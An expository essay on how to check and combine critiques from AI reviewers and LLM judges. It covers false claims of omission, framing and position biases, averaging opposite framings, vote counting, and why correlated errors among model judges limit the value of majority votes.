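Claims that something is missing deserve particular suspicion. In a study by Kim and colleagues, scientists who rated AI reviews made 260 comments on the models' weaknesses, and 37 of those comments were about models reporting something as missing when the paper contained it. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of future air quality failed to correct a known bias in climate models. The objection sounded expert because the bias is real, but the paper gave an equation for correcting it.

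If an evaluator says that a work omits something, a single quotation is enough to refute the claim, but confirming it requires searching the whole work, including appendices, for several different words. Someone checking whether the library proposal omits staff costs should also search for "wages", "salaries" and "budget".

For calculations and citations, a tool can be more reliable than another opinion. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) built Skepthical, a reviewing program that tests equations with computer algebra, recalculates figures with code, and compares statements about other papers with those papers. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors, while none of the eleven other AI reviewers found more than 27%. It had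 no such lead in machine learning, where the models seem to have learned the literature better. Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors in astrophysics with detailed instructions alone, and 91% when it could also run code.

Skepthical missed about half of the citation errors even when it had the cited papers, so a tool finding no errors in a passage doesn't prove that the passage is sound. On papers without planted errors, most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and complaints about mathematics were the main source of false positives.

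### How often criticism is correct

Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists check real reviews in this way. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, with each paper going to someone who worked in its subfield. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three models, which could also read supplementary files and computer code. The last column gives the share of criticisms that were correct, in the top category for significance and backed by sufficient evidence:

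| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The models were wrong more often than each paper's best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms tended to matter more. The scientists chose the best human reviewer after rating the individual criticisms, which favoured that reviewer. But the models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while one human reviewer made 72. That limit may have favoured the models by leaving out their weaker points.

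The ratings are also less reliable than they appear. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed about correctness on 86% of them. But because most criticisms were correct, two people who usually answered "correct" would often agree even if they disagreed about the doubtful cases. The published figures imply that both scientists accepted 743 criticisms, both rejected 36, and they split on the other 129. When one called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time.

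Because the ratings were lopsided, two standard measures of agreement on correctness gave very different results. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was only 0.28, while Gwet's AC1, which handles lopsided ratings differently, was 0.82. On the three levels of significance, the scientists agreed 60% of the time. Random disagreement tends to hide differences between reviewers more than it creates them, so the gaps in the table may well be real. But a single expert's judgment that a criticism is wrong is weak evidence against it.

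Human criticism needs checking too. Liu, Guo and colleagues examined reviews from the 2021 NeurIPS machine learning conference and found that the reviewed papers clearly refuted 18.2% of the concrete claims that could be judged. A language model made these judgments using the final versions of the papers, so some authors may have added the refuting material in response to the reviews.

Phan and colleagues applied a similar check to five automated reviewing systems on 600 machine-learning papers. A model compared each alleged flaw with the paper and counted it as invented if the reviewer had made it up, misread the paper or asked for something unreasonable. About 3.6% of the flaws alleged by Reviewer2 were invented, compared with 16.2% for CycleReviewer. Both figures are lower bounds, because the model tended not to reject vague complaints that could apply to almost any paper. Reviewer2 shows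 that a long list of criticisms can contain few invented ones. It found 64% of the critical flaws that any reviewer had correctly identified, compared with 31% for human reviews.

A criticism that only one reviewer raises is nearly as likely to be correct as one that several share, so a writer shouldn't dismiss it merely because nobody else made it. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, 81.8% of the models' criticisms that no human had made were correct, compared with 84.4% of those that a human had also made. The criticisms that no human had made were somewhat less likely to be highly significant (57.6% against 63.5%). Phan and colleagues' checking model similarly accepted 94.2% of flaws raised by one reviewer and 96.4% of flaws raised by several, though it wasn't given the number of reviewers who had raised each flaw.

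### True criticisms can be a biased selection

Removing false claims doesn't make a critique balanced, because evaluators also differ in which true faults they report. Guo found a large effect of this kind between versions of the same model. Two versions of Claude Opus reviewed 183 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, under identical instructions. Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 62% of them, while Opus 5.5, released about seven months later, favoured accepting 10%, including none that Opus 4.6 had favoured rejecting. Two versions of Gemini differed by a similar amount, 53 percentage points. On a smaller set of papers, the two Opus versions still differed by 79 points when both were told that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions.

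To see how much of this came from the critiques, Guo removed all scores and recommendations from both versions' reviews of 79 papers. Each version then rated its own critiques and the other's without seeing the papers. The figures are the shares of critiques that led to a rating in favour of acceptance:

| Author of the critique | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 28% | 49% |
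| Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

The two raters accepted the later version's critiques less often than the earlier version's, by 28 and 42 points, an average of 35. The drop was also 35 points when GPT-6.1 Sol rated the same critiques, so it doesn't depend on models judging their own writing. Harsh wording explains only part of the drop, because GPT-6.1 Sol's acceptance rate was still 24 points lower for the later version's critiques after another model had rewritten every critique in neutral language.

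The later critiques also listed far more weaknesses, with a median of 27 per paper in neutral form, compared with 12 for the earlier version. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these lists against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of the later version's weaknesses and 87% of the earlier version's. It judged that the text contradicted 5% and 8%, and left the rest undecided. That is roughly 22 supported weaknesses per paper for the later version and 10 for the earlier one. Deleting every contradicted claim would remove about one item from each list and barely change the imbalance.

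Both the number and the kind of weaknesses changed, and Guo didn't vary them separately. Opus 4.6 questioned a paper's novelty in 18% of its reviews, while later Claude models did so in 46% to 83%. Letting the rater read the paper as well didn't fully correct for the selection of weaknesses. On the 22 papers where Guo tried this, the later models' critiques still lowered acceptance by 36 points, compared with 47 when the rater saw only the critique.

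These differences arose between versions of a model, but asking for everything wrong with a report could lengthen the list of criticisms in the same way. The choice of which points to include can also favour the author. In Preiss and Yang's experiment with suggested grades, the models' reviews of overrated papers missed most of the weaknesses that specialists had named, but their reviews of underrated papers covered over three-quarters of the strengths.

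A writer revising a report can use a list of 22 true faults, as long as they rank the faults by importance. A pipeline that treats a long list as a sign of poor work will make mistakes, because the length also depends on the evaluator. Comparing reports with one another is safer than applying a fixed standard. On 57 papers, the two Opus versions' rankings correlated at 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 points.

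Asking the same specific questions about every piece of work gives the evaluator less choice over which faults to raise. It can also reveal faults that a general request misses. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites an early experiment in which GPT-4 was better at finding planted errors when asked to look for errors than when asked to review the paper. Zubeldia and colleagues compared a one-sentence request for a referee's report with nearly a thousand lines of instructions on what to check. With the longer instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate in astrophysics rose from 12% to 37% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 37% to 53%, while GPT-5.5 found about 61% either way.

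Liu, Guo and colleagues derived a checklist of 100 questions from past reviews and had a model answer them for each paper. In a small test, 20 people ranked papers with and without the completed checklist. Their order differed from the conference's own ranking for 22% of pairs with the checklist and 48% without it. But everyone who relies on the same checklist may overlook the same faults. In simulations with LLM reviewers, panels of about ten were equally accurate with and without a checklist.

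### Claims that resist checking

A complaint that an idea isn't new is harder to verify than praise for its novelty. Phan and colleagues searched the literature for evidence on reviewers' statements about novelty. Finding nothing similar supported the praise, but supporting a complaint required a specific earlier paper. The search recovered only 34% of the works that reviewers had cited, and auditors judged the evidence sufficient for only 17% of the statements. A failed search is therefore no reason to reject a complaint. The best response is to ask the critic for the earlier work and compare the two documents. In the library example, the writer should ask which towns tried Sunday opening. If the model can't name any, the claim remains unsupported, though it could still be true.

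Judging whether a criticism is important can require knowledge that the work doesn't contain. Someone outside a field can confirm that a detail is missing from a paper without knowing whether anyone in the field would expect it. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail to let outsiders reproduce its analysis. The expert who rated this criticism agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps such material internally and that authors don't normally publish it. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study mentioned ignorance of a field's customs more often than any other weakness, in 54 of their 260 comments.

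When a criticism is a matter of taste, the writer can only look for an observation behind it. "The prose is lifeless" might mean that every sentence is the same length or that the proposal never mentions an actual library user. The writer can check either of these and then decide whether to change it. If the critic can't point to anything specific, the writer has learned one person's reaction but has nothing to correct.

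### When the checker is also a model

A pipeline that handles thousands of critiques will probably use a model to check them, and that model has biases of its own. The harsh critique of the 100-passage report contained 57 objections, of which 19 (33%) were right. Suppose a checker confirms 18 of those 19. If it also confirms 8 of the 38 false objections, 18 of the 26 confirmed objections are right, or 69%. If it instead confirms 30 of the false ones, 18 of 48 are right, or 38%, which is hardly better than before checking.

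High agreement with experts doesn't rule out such leniency. When Claude Opus 4.7 rated the 908 criticisms that two scientists had rated, it agreed with the experts on correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. But the experts called about 89% of these criticisms correct, so a checker that approved everything would have done just as well. Kim and colleagues also built a benchmark in which a model does the rating. On that benchmark, 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards, compared with 60% when the scientists did the rating. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures were 53% and 50%. The two sets of reviews may have differed, but the automated rater seems to have been lenient, and much more so towards GPT-5.2 than Gemini 3.0 Pro.

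The checker should see the neutral version of each claim and the work itself, but nothing about the author or the original request. Guo's checker could answer that the text supported the claim, contradicted it or left it undecided. The last option matters because, in the experiment with restaurant recommendations, models often treated missing confirmation as proof of a fault. Requiring a quotation with every answer makes mistakes easier to spot.

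Tone is best checked separately from a review's claims, because a hostile reviewer can still be right. *TADDLE* (Duan and Li, 2026) uses one tool to compare a review's claims with the paper and another to look for hostility and double standards. Hostility is easy to recognise. Pairs of experts agreed almost perfectly about which reviews were hostile (a kappa of 0.94) but less well about which were deficient overall (0.64).

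People also need to audit the checker's decisions. *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (2026) proposes that they re-examine a random 10%, which is 20 decisions in a batch of 200 claims. Even if people agreed with all 20, the checker's true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 60 agreements in a row. The size of the audit should therefore depend on how much error the pipeline can tolerate, because a fixed percentage gives too few checks in a small batch.

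## Combining critiques made under different framings

Checking every claim against the work takes time, and a reader can't check an overall score this way. Asking for the same evaluation under several framings helps with both problems. Averaging the scores can cancel some of the effect of the wording, and counting how many framings produce a given claim shows which claims to check first.

### Averaging scores

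A score is the sum of four parts:

**score = quality + constant lean + framing effect + noise**

Quality is the rating the work deserves. The constant lean is how far the evaluator overrates or underrates the work when asked neutrally. The framing effect is the additional shift caused by a slanted request, and noise is variation between runs.

Suppose a report deserves a 6 and the evaluator scores every report one point too high, a lean of +1. The flattering request adds 1.5 points and the harsh one subtracts 1.5. Ignoring noise, the two scores are 8.5 and 5.5, and their average is 7. Averaging cancels the framing effects but leaves the whole lean. If the harsh request subtracts 2.5 points instead, the scores are 8.5 and 4.5, and the average is 6.5. The harsh effect is now one point larger than the flattering one, and averaging leaves half of that difference. Here, the remaining half point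 brings the average closer to 6, but with a lean of −1 it would take the average further away.

In the symmetric case, a single neutral request would also have scored the report at 7. Averaging is useful because it is often hard to know whether a wording is neutral. "Please assess this report" might already encourage praise, and two requests biased in opposite directions are easier to write than one with no bias.

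The cancellation fails near the ends of the scale. If the report deserves a 9, the flattering score would be 11.5 but is capped at 10. The harsh score is 8.5, so the average is 9.25 instead of 10.

Varying the wording across several requests is also better than repeating one wording. For evaluator A in the invented test with 15 requests, framing had a variance of about 0.9 and run-to-run variation had a variance of 0.5. Picking one wording at random and averaging three answers to it leaves an error variance of 0.9 + 0.5/3, or about 1.07. Picking three wordings at random and sending each once leaves (0.9 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.47. For evaluator B, which showed no framing effect, both methods leave about 0.79, so varying the wording doesn't increase the error. These figures exclude the constant lean.

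Psychologists have long used the same method in questionnaires to offset acquiescence bias, which Hwang and colleagues measured in LLM judges. A balanced questionnaire pairs statements such as "I am talkative" with opposites such as "I am quiet" and reverses the scores of the opposites. Suppose a person's true answers on a scale from 1 to 5 are 4 and 2, but a tendency to agree adds half a point to each, giving 4.5 and 2.5. Reversing the second gives 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, and the average of 4.5 and 3.5 is the true value, 4. The method doesn't help with a person who wants to seem talkative, because that person would raise the first answer and lower the second, and both changes raise the average.

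BBQ, a test of social bias in language models, has a similar design. It describes a situation involving people from two social groups and asks which of them fits a description, sometimes a negative one. Often the text doesn't give the answer, and the model should say so. A score of 0 means no bias, and a positive score means the model's answers follow the stereotype. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) scored the negatively worded questions separately from the others. On questions about disability, the small model LLaMA-3.2-3B scored +28.1 under negative wording and −13.3 under the other wording. The average, 7.4, is a fair estimate of the model's constant bias, but using only one wording makes the bias look much larger.

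### Counting how many framings a claim survives

Signal detection theory predicts that if framing changes only the evaluator's threshold, the objections made under different framings will be nested. The evidence against each passage is the same every time, so evidence that exceeds a high threshold also exceeds every lower one. In the 100-passage report, the flattering critique's 14 objections would all be among the neutral critique's 32, which would all be among the harsh critique's 57.

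A majority vote is pointless in this situation. A passage gets at least two of the three votes exactly when the neutral request produces an objection, so the vote matches the neutral verdict but takes three requests instead of one. Keeping every objection from any of the critiques gives the harsh critique, and keeping only the objections that all three share gives the flattering one.

The number of votes is still informative, because it sorts the passages into four groups:

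| Framings that produce an objection | Flawed passages | Sound passages | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Two | 6 | 12 | 33% |
| One | 3 | 22 | 12% |
| None | 1 | 42 | 2% |

With only the neutral critique, a writer would know that half of its 32 objections are right but not which ones to trust more. The count separates them into 14 strong objections and 18 weaker ones. An objection found only in the harsh critique is a reason to think the passage is probably sound. It has a 12% chance of being right, compared with a 20% chance that a passage picked at random is flawed, because the model didn't object to the passage when asked neutrally.

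A writer who checks the objections in order of votes finds 10 flaws in the first 14 checks and 16 in the first 32. A writer who worked through the harsh critique in random order would find about 5 in the first 14 checks and 11 in the first 32.

Adding up the votes from three yes-or-no critiques gives each passage a score from 0 to 3. This is useful for models whose stated confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, like Qwen3-Next in the restaurant experiment. If we pick one flawed and one sound passage at random, the flawed one has more votes 86% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 80% for the neutral critique alone.

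### What independent errors would add

Nested objections are one extreme. At the other, the evaluator makes a new and independent error about each passage under each framing. Averaging the evidence from *k* framings doesn't change the distance between the averages for flawed and sound passages, but it divides the standard deviation by √*k*. The sensitivity of the combined judgment is therefore:

**combined d′ = √*k* × d′**

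For three framings, each with a d′ of 1.68, the combined d′ is 2.91. With the threshold at the midpoint, the hit rate would be about 93% and the false-alarm rate about 7%, compared with 80% and 20% for one neutral critique.

A reader who has only yes-or-no objections can't average the evidence, but even a vote would help. This table applies each rule to the three critiques of the 100-passage report:

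| Rule | Nested objections: right / wrong | Independent errors: right / wrong (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Union | 19 / 38 | 19.9 / 48.1 |
| Majority | 16 / 16 | 17.5 / 9.5 |
| Intersection | 10 / 4 | 7.6 / 0.4 |

When the critiques' errors are independent, the majority vote catches slightly more flaws than the neutral critique and produces far fewer false objections. Objections in the intersection are almost always right, but they miss most of the flaws. The union includes nearly every flaw, but it also includes false objections to more than half of the sound passages.

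Real critiques probably fall between these extremes, and their overlap roughly indicates where. Every neutral objection reappears in the harsh critique if the objections are nested, while about 9 of the 32 would be missing from it if the errors are independent. Part of any independence will come from random variation between runs, which repeating a single wording would average out just as well. The remaining errors tend to be shared because the same model wrote all three critiques, and the benefit of voting falls quickly as errors become more correlated.

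### Consulting advisers with opposite biases

Opposite framings resemble two human advisers with opposite interests. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, study a decision maker who consults two biased experts one after the other. As in Crawford and Sobel's theory, the experts choose their words to influence the decision. Consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. Even with opposite biases, the decision maker can't learn everything the experts know from a single round, but may be able to from a longer debate in which they can rebut each other.

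The first result doesn't carry over to evaluators with fixed thresholds. Two lenient evaluators can be worth consulting if one is more lenient than the other, because a passage that only the stricter one objects to falls between those both object to and those neither does. If a model's bias is fixed, a second request biased in the same direction can still help sort its claims, though averaging the two scores would leave most of the bias.

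Two biased experts can be much more informative when the question has more than one dimension. Suppose a reader wants to know how rigorous and how readable a report is. One critic wants the reader to overrate the report's rigour but has no reason to mislead anyone about its readability. The other has a reason to mislead only about readability. The reader can learn both qualities by trusting the first critic on readability and the second on rigour.

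*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that this generally works, however large the conflict of interest. For each expert there is usually a direction in which the expert's interests match the decision maker's, and the decision maker relies on the expert only in that direction. With two experts and two dimensions, the two directions together cover both dimensions unless the experts' biases lie along the same line. Battaglini's 1999 draft gives the 1977 debate over the US Clean Air Act as an example. Environmentalists supplied evidence about health and the car industry supplied evidence about jobs. Each side mostly ignored the other's subject, but Congress still learned a good deal about both.

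Flattering and harsh requests don't meet Battaglini's condition, because both biases lie along the line from praise to blame. The draft also shows that with only one dimension, full revelation depends on implausible beliefs and breaks down if the experts occasionally make mistakes. Two requests with different slants would match the theory better, for example one from a user proud of the argument and another from a user proud of the prose. Each critique would then be more trustworthy on the part its user has no feelings about. However, the theory assumes the experts know the truth, and a model may miss a flaw under every framing.

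### Averaging one's own contrary estimates

People can also try to act as their own opposing adviser. In Herzog and Hertwig's *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), 101 students estimated the dates of 40 historical events twice. For the second estimate, half of them had to assume that their first was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a different estimate. The others just estimated again.

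Averaging a person's two estimates reduced the error by 4.1% for people who argued against themselves and by 0.3% for people who just tried again. Averaging with another participant's estimate reduced it by 7.1%. Herzog and Hertwig explain these differences by how often two estimates bracket the truth, with one too early and the other too late. If both are too early, their average is no better than one of them picked at random. The estimates bracketed the truth in 13.6% of cases for people who argued against themselves, 7.9% for people who just tried again and 17.6% for pairs of different people.

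Herzog and Hertwig also show that averaging in a second estimate from the opposite side of the truth reduces the error as long as the second estimate's error is less than three times the first's. For example, if a report deserves a 6 and the flattering request gives it an 8, averaging with the harsh score helps as long as the harsh score is above 0. But if the first request was nearly neutral and gave a 6.5, a harsh score below 4.5 makes the average worse than the first score.

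The benefit of contradicting oneself may not be real. White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed Herzog and Hertwig's data and found that averaging each person's two answers reduced the typical error by 5.1 years in both groups, from about 131 years. People given no special instructions repeated their first answer exactly 20.2% of the time, compared with 0.7% for those asked to contradict themselves. Herzog and Hertwig had used each person's median improvement across the 40 events, and repeated answers count as zero improvement. In the group without special instructions, the median was exactly zero for 29 of the 51 people, even though their averaged answers were more accurate overall.

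White and Antonakis's comparison seems more informative because it doesn't depend on how many answers stayed the same. It suggests that a second estimate helps a little, whether or not the person tries to disagree with the first. Tests of opposite framings on language models need a similar control, since averaging over two framings is only worthwhile if it beats averaging two answers to the same request.

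### Swapping the order of two answers

The order in which a judge sees two answers is a kind of framing, and the usual remedy is to ask again with the order reversed. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared a plain request with eight ways of reducing bias, using five models released in 2024 and 2025. In the order-swapping method, the judge's choice stands if it is the same both times, and otherwise the result is a tie. A combined method also swaps the order, but has the judge score five criteria and reason step by step. Both methods take two calls per comparison.

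The table shows how often the result matched the right answer on two benchmarks. MT-Bench contains ordinary pairs of answers labeled with human preferences. LLMBar contains pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Swap | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Swap | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
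| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 81.0% |

Order swapping helped slightly on MT-Bench and hurt every model on LLMBar, because disagreements between the two calls count as ties. A second call can therefore turn a right choice into a tie, but it can't turn a wrong choice into a right one. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so every tie is a mistake. On MT-Bench, people called 24% of the pairs ties, while four of the five models did so only 3–4% of the time under the plain request, so many of the extra ties were correct.

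The same trade-off applies to critiques. Throwing out every claim that two framings disagree about protects a writer from false objections, but it discards valid claims about flaws that only one framing revealed. Keeping the disputed claims at a lower priority avoids this loss.

Soumik's results also show how a constant lean can survive a change of framing. The judges hardly favoured either position when both answers were identical, so swapping had little to correct. But four of them strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. They scored between 0.40 and 0.76 on a scale where 0 is no preference and 1 is always choosing the formatted answer. Swapping the order changed these scores by at most 0.06. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had more effect, reducing Claude's preference from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. Step-by-step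 reasoning by itself takes only one call. It didn't lower any judge's accuracy on either benchmark, and it raised Claude's on LLMBar from 74% to 87%.

### Varying the prompt or the model

Judges in a group can differ in their instructions, rating scales or underlying models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared these options on a second task, in which ten models rated how positive or how toxic sentences were. Each model used three levels of detail in its instructions and four rating scales, for 120 designs in total. The researchers converted every rating to a 1-to-7 scale, compared it with average human ratings, and measured the bias of groups of three designs.

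Using three different models, with everything else free to vary, reduced the average size of the bias by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. When all three models had the same instructions and scale, the reductions were 28% and 19%. Using one model and varying only how detailed its instructions were helped less. Varying only the scale appeared to reduce bias on toxicity by 25%, but the reduction fell to 5% after the researchers removed one scale, from −3 to 3, that had produced unusually large errors.

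These results fit the algebra of averaging. Each model tended to rate too high or too low, so different models could cancel one another's bias, but different prompts for the same model mostly shared it. The instructions varied in detail but not in slant, so the experiment doesn't show how well opposite framings would cancel each other's bias. The gains were also small in absolute terms, because a single design was off by only about 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity. Most of the benefit came from adding a second judge, and going beyond three added little.

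### Showing the model the opposite framing

A model can consider both framings before it settles on an answer, instead of combining finished answers. In DeFrame, a method from Lim and colleagues, the model first answers the question and then rewrites the question in the opposite framing. For example, it might turn "men are more rational than women" into "women are more emotional than men". It uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering consistently, then revises its first answer to follow the guideline. This takes four calls per question.

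Lim and colleagues define framing disparity as the bias under positive framing minus the bias under negative framing. On BBQ, DeFrame reduced this disparity by an average of 92% across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and reduced the overall bias score by 93%.

To find out which steps mattered, they added them one at a time. These are the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B:

| Steps included | BBQ disability: disparity | BBQ gender: disparity | BBQ race: disparity |
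|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | −12.3 | −3.9 | −6.0 |
| Revision | 2.1 | −5.1 | −1.0 |
| Revision and guideline | 3.4 | −2.8 | 0.8 |
| Revision, guideline and opposite framing | 0.2 | −2.5 | −0.8 |

For disability and race, asking the model to revise its answer produced most of the improvement. The opposite framing made a clear further difference only for disability. Someone who wants a more balanced critique could therefore try a plain request for revision before making all four calls.

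The method may also work less well for criticism than it does on BBQ. On the questions that Lim and colleagues used, "unknown" is always the right answer, so anything that makes a model more cautious reduces both its bias and its framing disparity. A critic that answered "unknown" about every passage would be consistent across framings but would identify no flaws.

Another of their tests counted harmful responses to prompts about stereotypes. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeFrame reduced the average rate from 4.7% to 1.7% and the gap between framings from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points. The rate therefore fell from about 6.3% to 2.6% under positive framing and from about 3.2% to 0.9% under negative framing. The model became safer under both framings, but its relative sensitivity to framing did not fall. Positive framing produced about twice as many harmful responses as negative framing before DeFrame was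 applied and nearly three times as many afterwards.

### A protocol for one report

A writer can combine framings with nine requests to one model:

1. Write a neutral request, a flattering one and a harsh one. The slanted requests should lean by similar amounts and express an attitude without alleging any particular fault. Keep the scale, format and length limit the same in all three.
2. Number the passages and ask for a yes-or-no objection to each, with a reason. Otherwise a claim may be missing only because the model had filled its list.
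3. Send each version three times, always in a new conversation. Count a claim under a framing if it appears in at least two of the three answers.
4. Strip the claims of evaluative wording and match them across framings. Two claims match only if they make the same criticism of the same target.
5. Check the claims against the work, starting with those that appear under all three framings. Stop when the next group is no longer worth the time.
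6. For an overall score, compare the average of the flattering and harsh scores with the average neutral score. If they differ by more than run-to-run variation can explain, either the two slants are unequal or the neutral request has a slant of its own. The scores can't show which, so it is best to treat the two averages as a range.

Anyone who can make more requests should probably add a second model before a fourth framing. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results suggest that a different model is more likely than another framing to offset the first model's constant bias.

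The protocol can't find a flaw that the model misses under every framing, such as the one in the last row of the survival table. A claim that survives all three framings can still be false. In the example, 4 of the 14 objections made under all three framings are false. A model that is reliably wrong about a point of statistics would repeat the same false objection however the user asked.

The counts are also misleading when the requests cover different topics. If one request is about the statistics and another is about the prose, a true claim will usually appear in only one of the critiques, so a majority vote would delete nearly everything. The right rule in that case is to keep every claim that appears in any of the critiques. A harsh framing can cause a milder version of this problem if it changes what the model treats as a flaw, as well as how readily the model objects.

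Errors in matching claims also lower the counts. GPT-5.4 recognised 87% of similar pairs in a study by Kim and colleagues. If a program with that rate compares each neutral claim with the flattering and harsh critiques, it will match a claim that appears in all three to both of the others only about 76% of the time (0.87 squared). A person matching claims for a single report can avoid most of these errors by reading the borderline pairs.

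Repeating every evaluation under several framings may not be worthwhile for a pipeline. A conference the size of AAAI would need about 23,000 extra reviews for each additional framing. Because a pipeline uses the same wording every time, its operators can instead measure the total bias once for each model and prompt, on a sample of work that experts have scored, and adjust the pass mark to match. This corrects the bias that stays the same across framings as well as the framing effect.

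## Why agreement between models can mislead

Varying the framing can't expose a mistake that a model makes under every framing, but asking other models might. If five of them raise the same objection, accepting it seems much safer, though how much safer depends on whether the models make their mistakes independently.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It holds when all voters have the same chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, that chance is above one half, and their mistakes are independent. Under these conditions, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine, and 98% with 25.

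The theorem also implies that if a common misconception leaves each voter with only a 40% chance of answering correctly, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If voters aren't independent, the gain from adding them can disappear, since nine voters who all repeat the same newspaper are no more accurate than the newspaper.

Most cases fall in between. Suppose two evaluators each judge 80 of the 100 passages in the example report correctly. If their mistakes are independent, we can expect both to be wrong on 4 passages. They then agree on 68 passages and are right on 64 of those, or 94%. If both are wrong on 12 passages instead, they agree on 84 and are right on 72 of those, or 86%. Shared mistakes make the evaluators agree more often, but their agreement is less trustworthy.

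### The effective number of votes

The correlation between two evaluators' errors, *ρ*, measures this overlap. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If each evaluator is wrong about a share *e* of the passages, and both are wrong about a share *j*, then *ρ* = (*j* − *e*²)/(*e*(1 − *e*)). For the pair that shares 12 mistakes, *ρ* = (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5.

Now take *k* evaluators whose errors all have the same variance, *σ*², and the same correlation with one another. The variance of the sum of their errors has *k* terms of *σ*², one for each evaluator, and *k*(*k* − 1) terms of *ρσ*², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average error, *σ*²[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]/*k*. The average of *n* independent errors has a variance of *σ*²/*n*. The two are equal when:

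***n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)**

As the number of evaluators grows, the effective number of independent votes approaches a limit of 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between evaluators. With a correlation of 0.5, two evaluators count as 1.33 independent votes, ten count as 1.82, and no number of evaluators can count as more than 2.

### Nine judges with about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people gave. A fourth dataset, RewardBench, contains pairs of chatbot answers in which one is known to be better.

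| Dataset | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority | Accuracy of the best judge | Majority accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the three language datasets, the judges' majority vote scored 8 to 22 percentage points lower than a majority vote of independent judges would have. The average correlation between judges on MNLI was 0.391. At that correlation, adding more similar judges can never provide the equivalent of more than about 2.6 independent votes, and the first five already provided 1.96.

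Unanimous verdicts were also wrong far more often than they would have been if the judges were independent. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong. With independent judges, the expected error rate was about 0.02%.

Question difficulty explains little of the models' tendency to fail together on MNLI. Kohli's prediction for independent judges allows for difficulty by grouping the questions by how much people disagreed about them. This explained only 7% of the gap, or 13.5% with finer groups. Some of the models' shared "errors" on ambiguous sentences may have been defensible readings, but even on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

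Choosing models from different companies helped little. Pairs from the same company had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). Rewording the request, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature left the effective number of votes almost unchanged. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94.

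More sophisticated ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and using a standard method that estimates each judge's pattern of errors from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap. A third method, which chose weights to reduce correlated errors, closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

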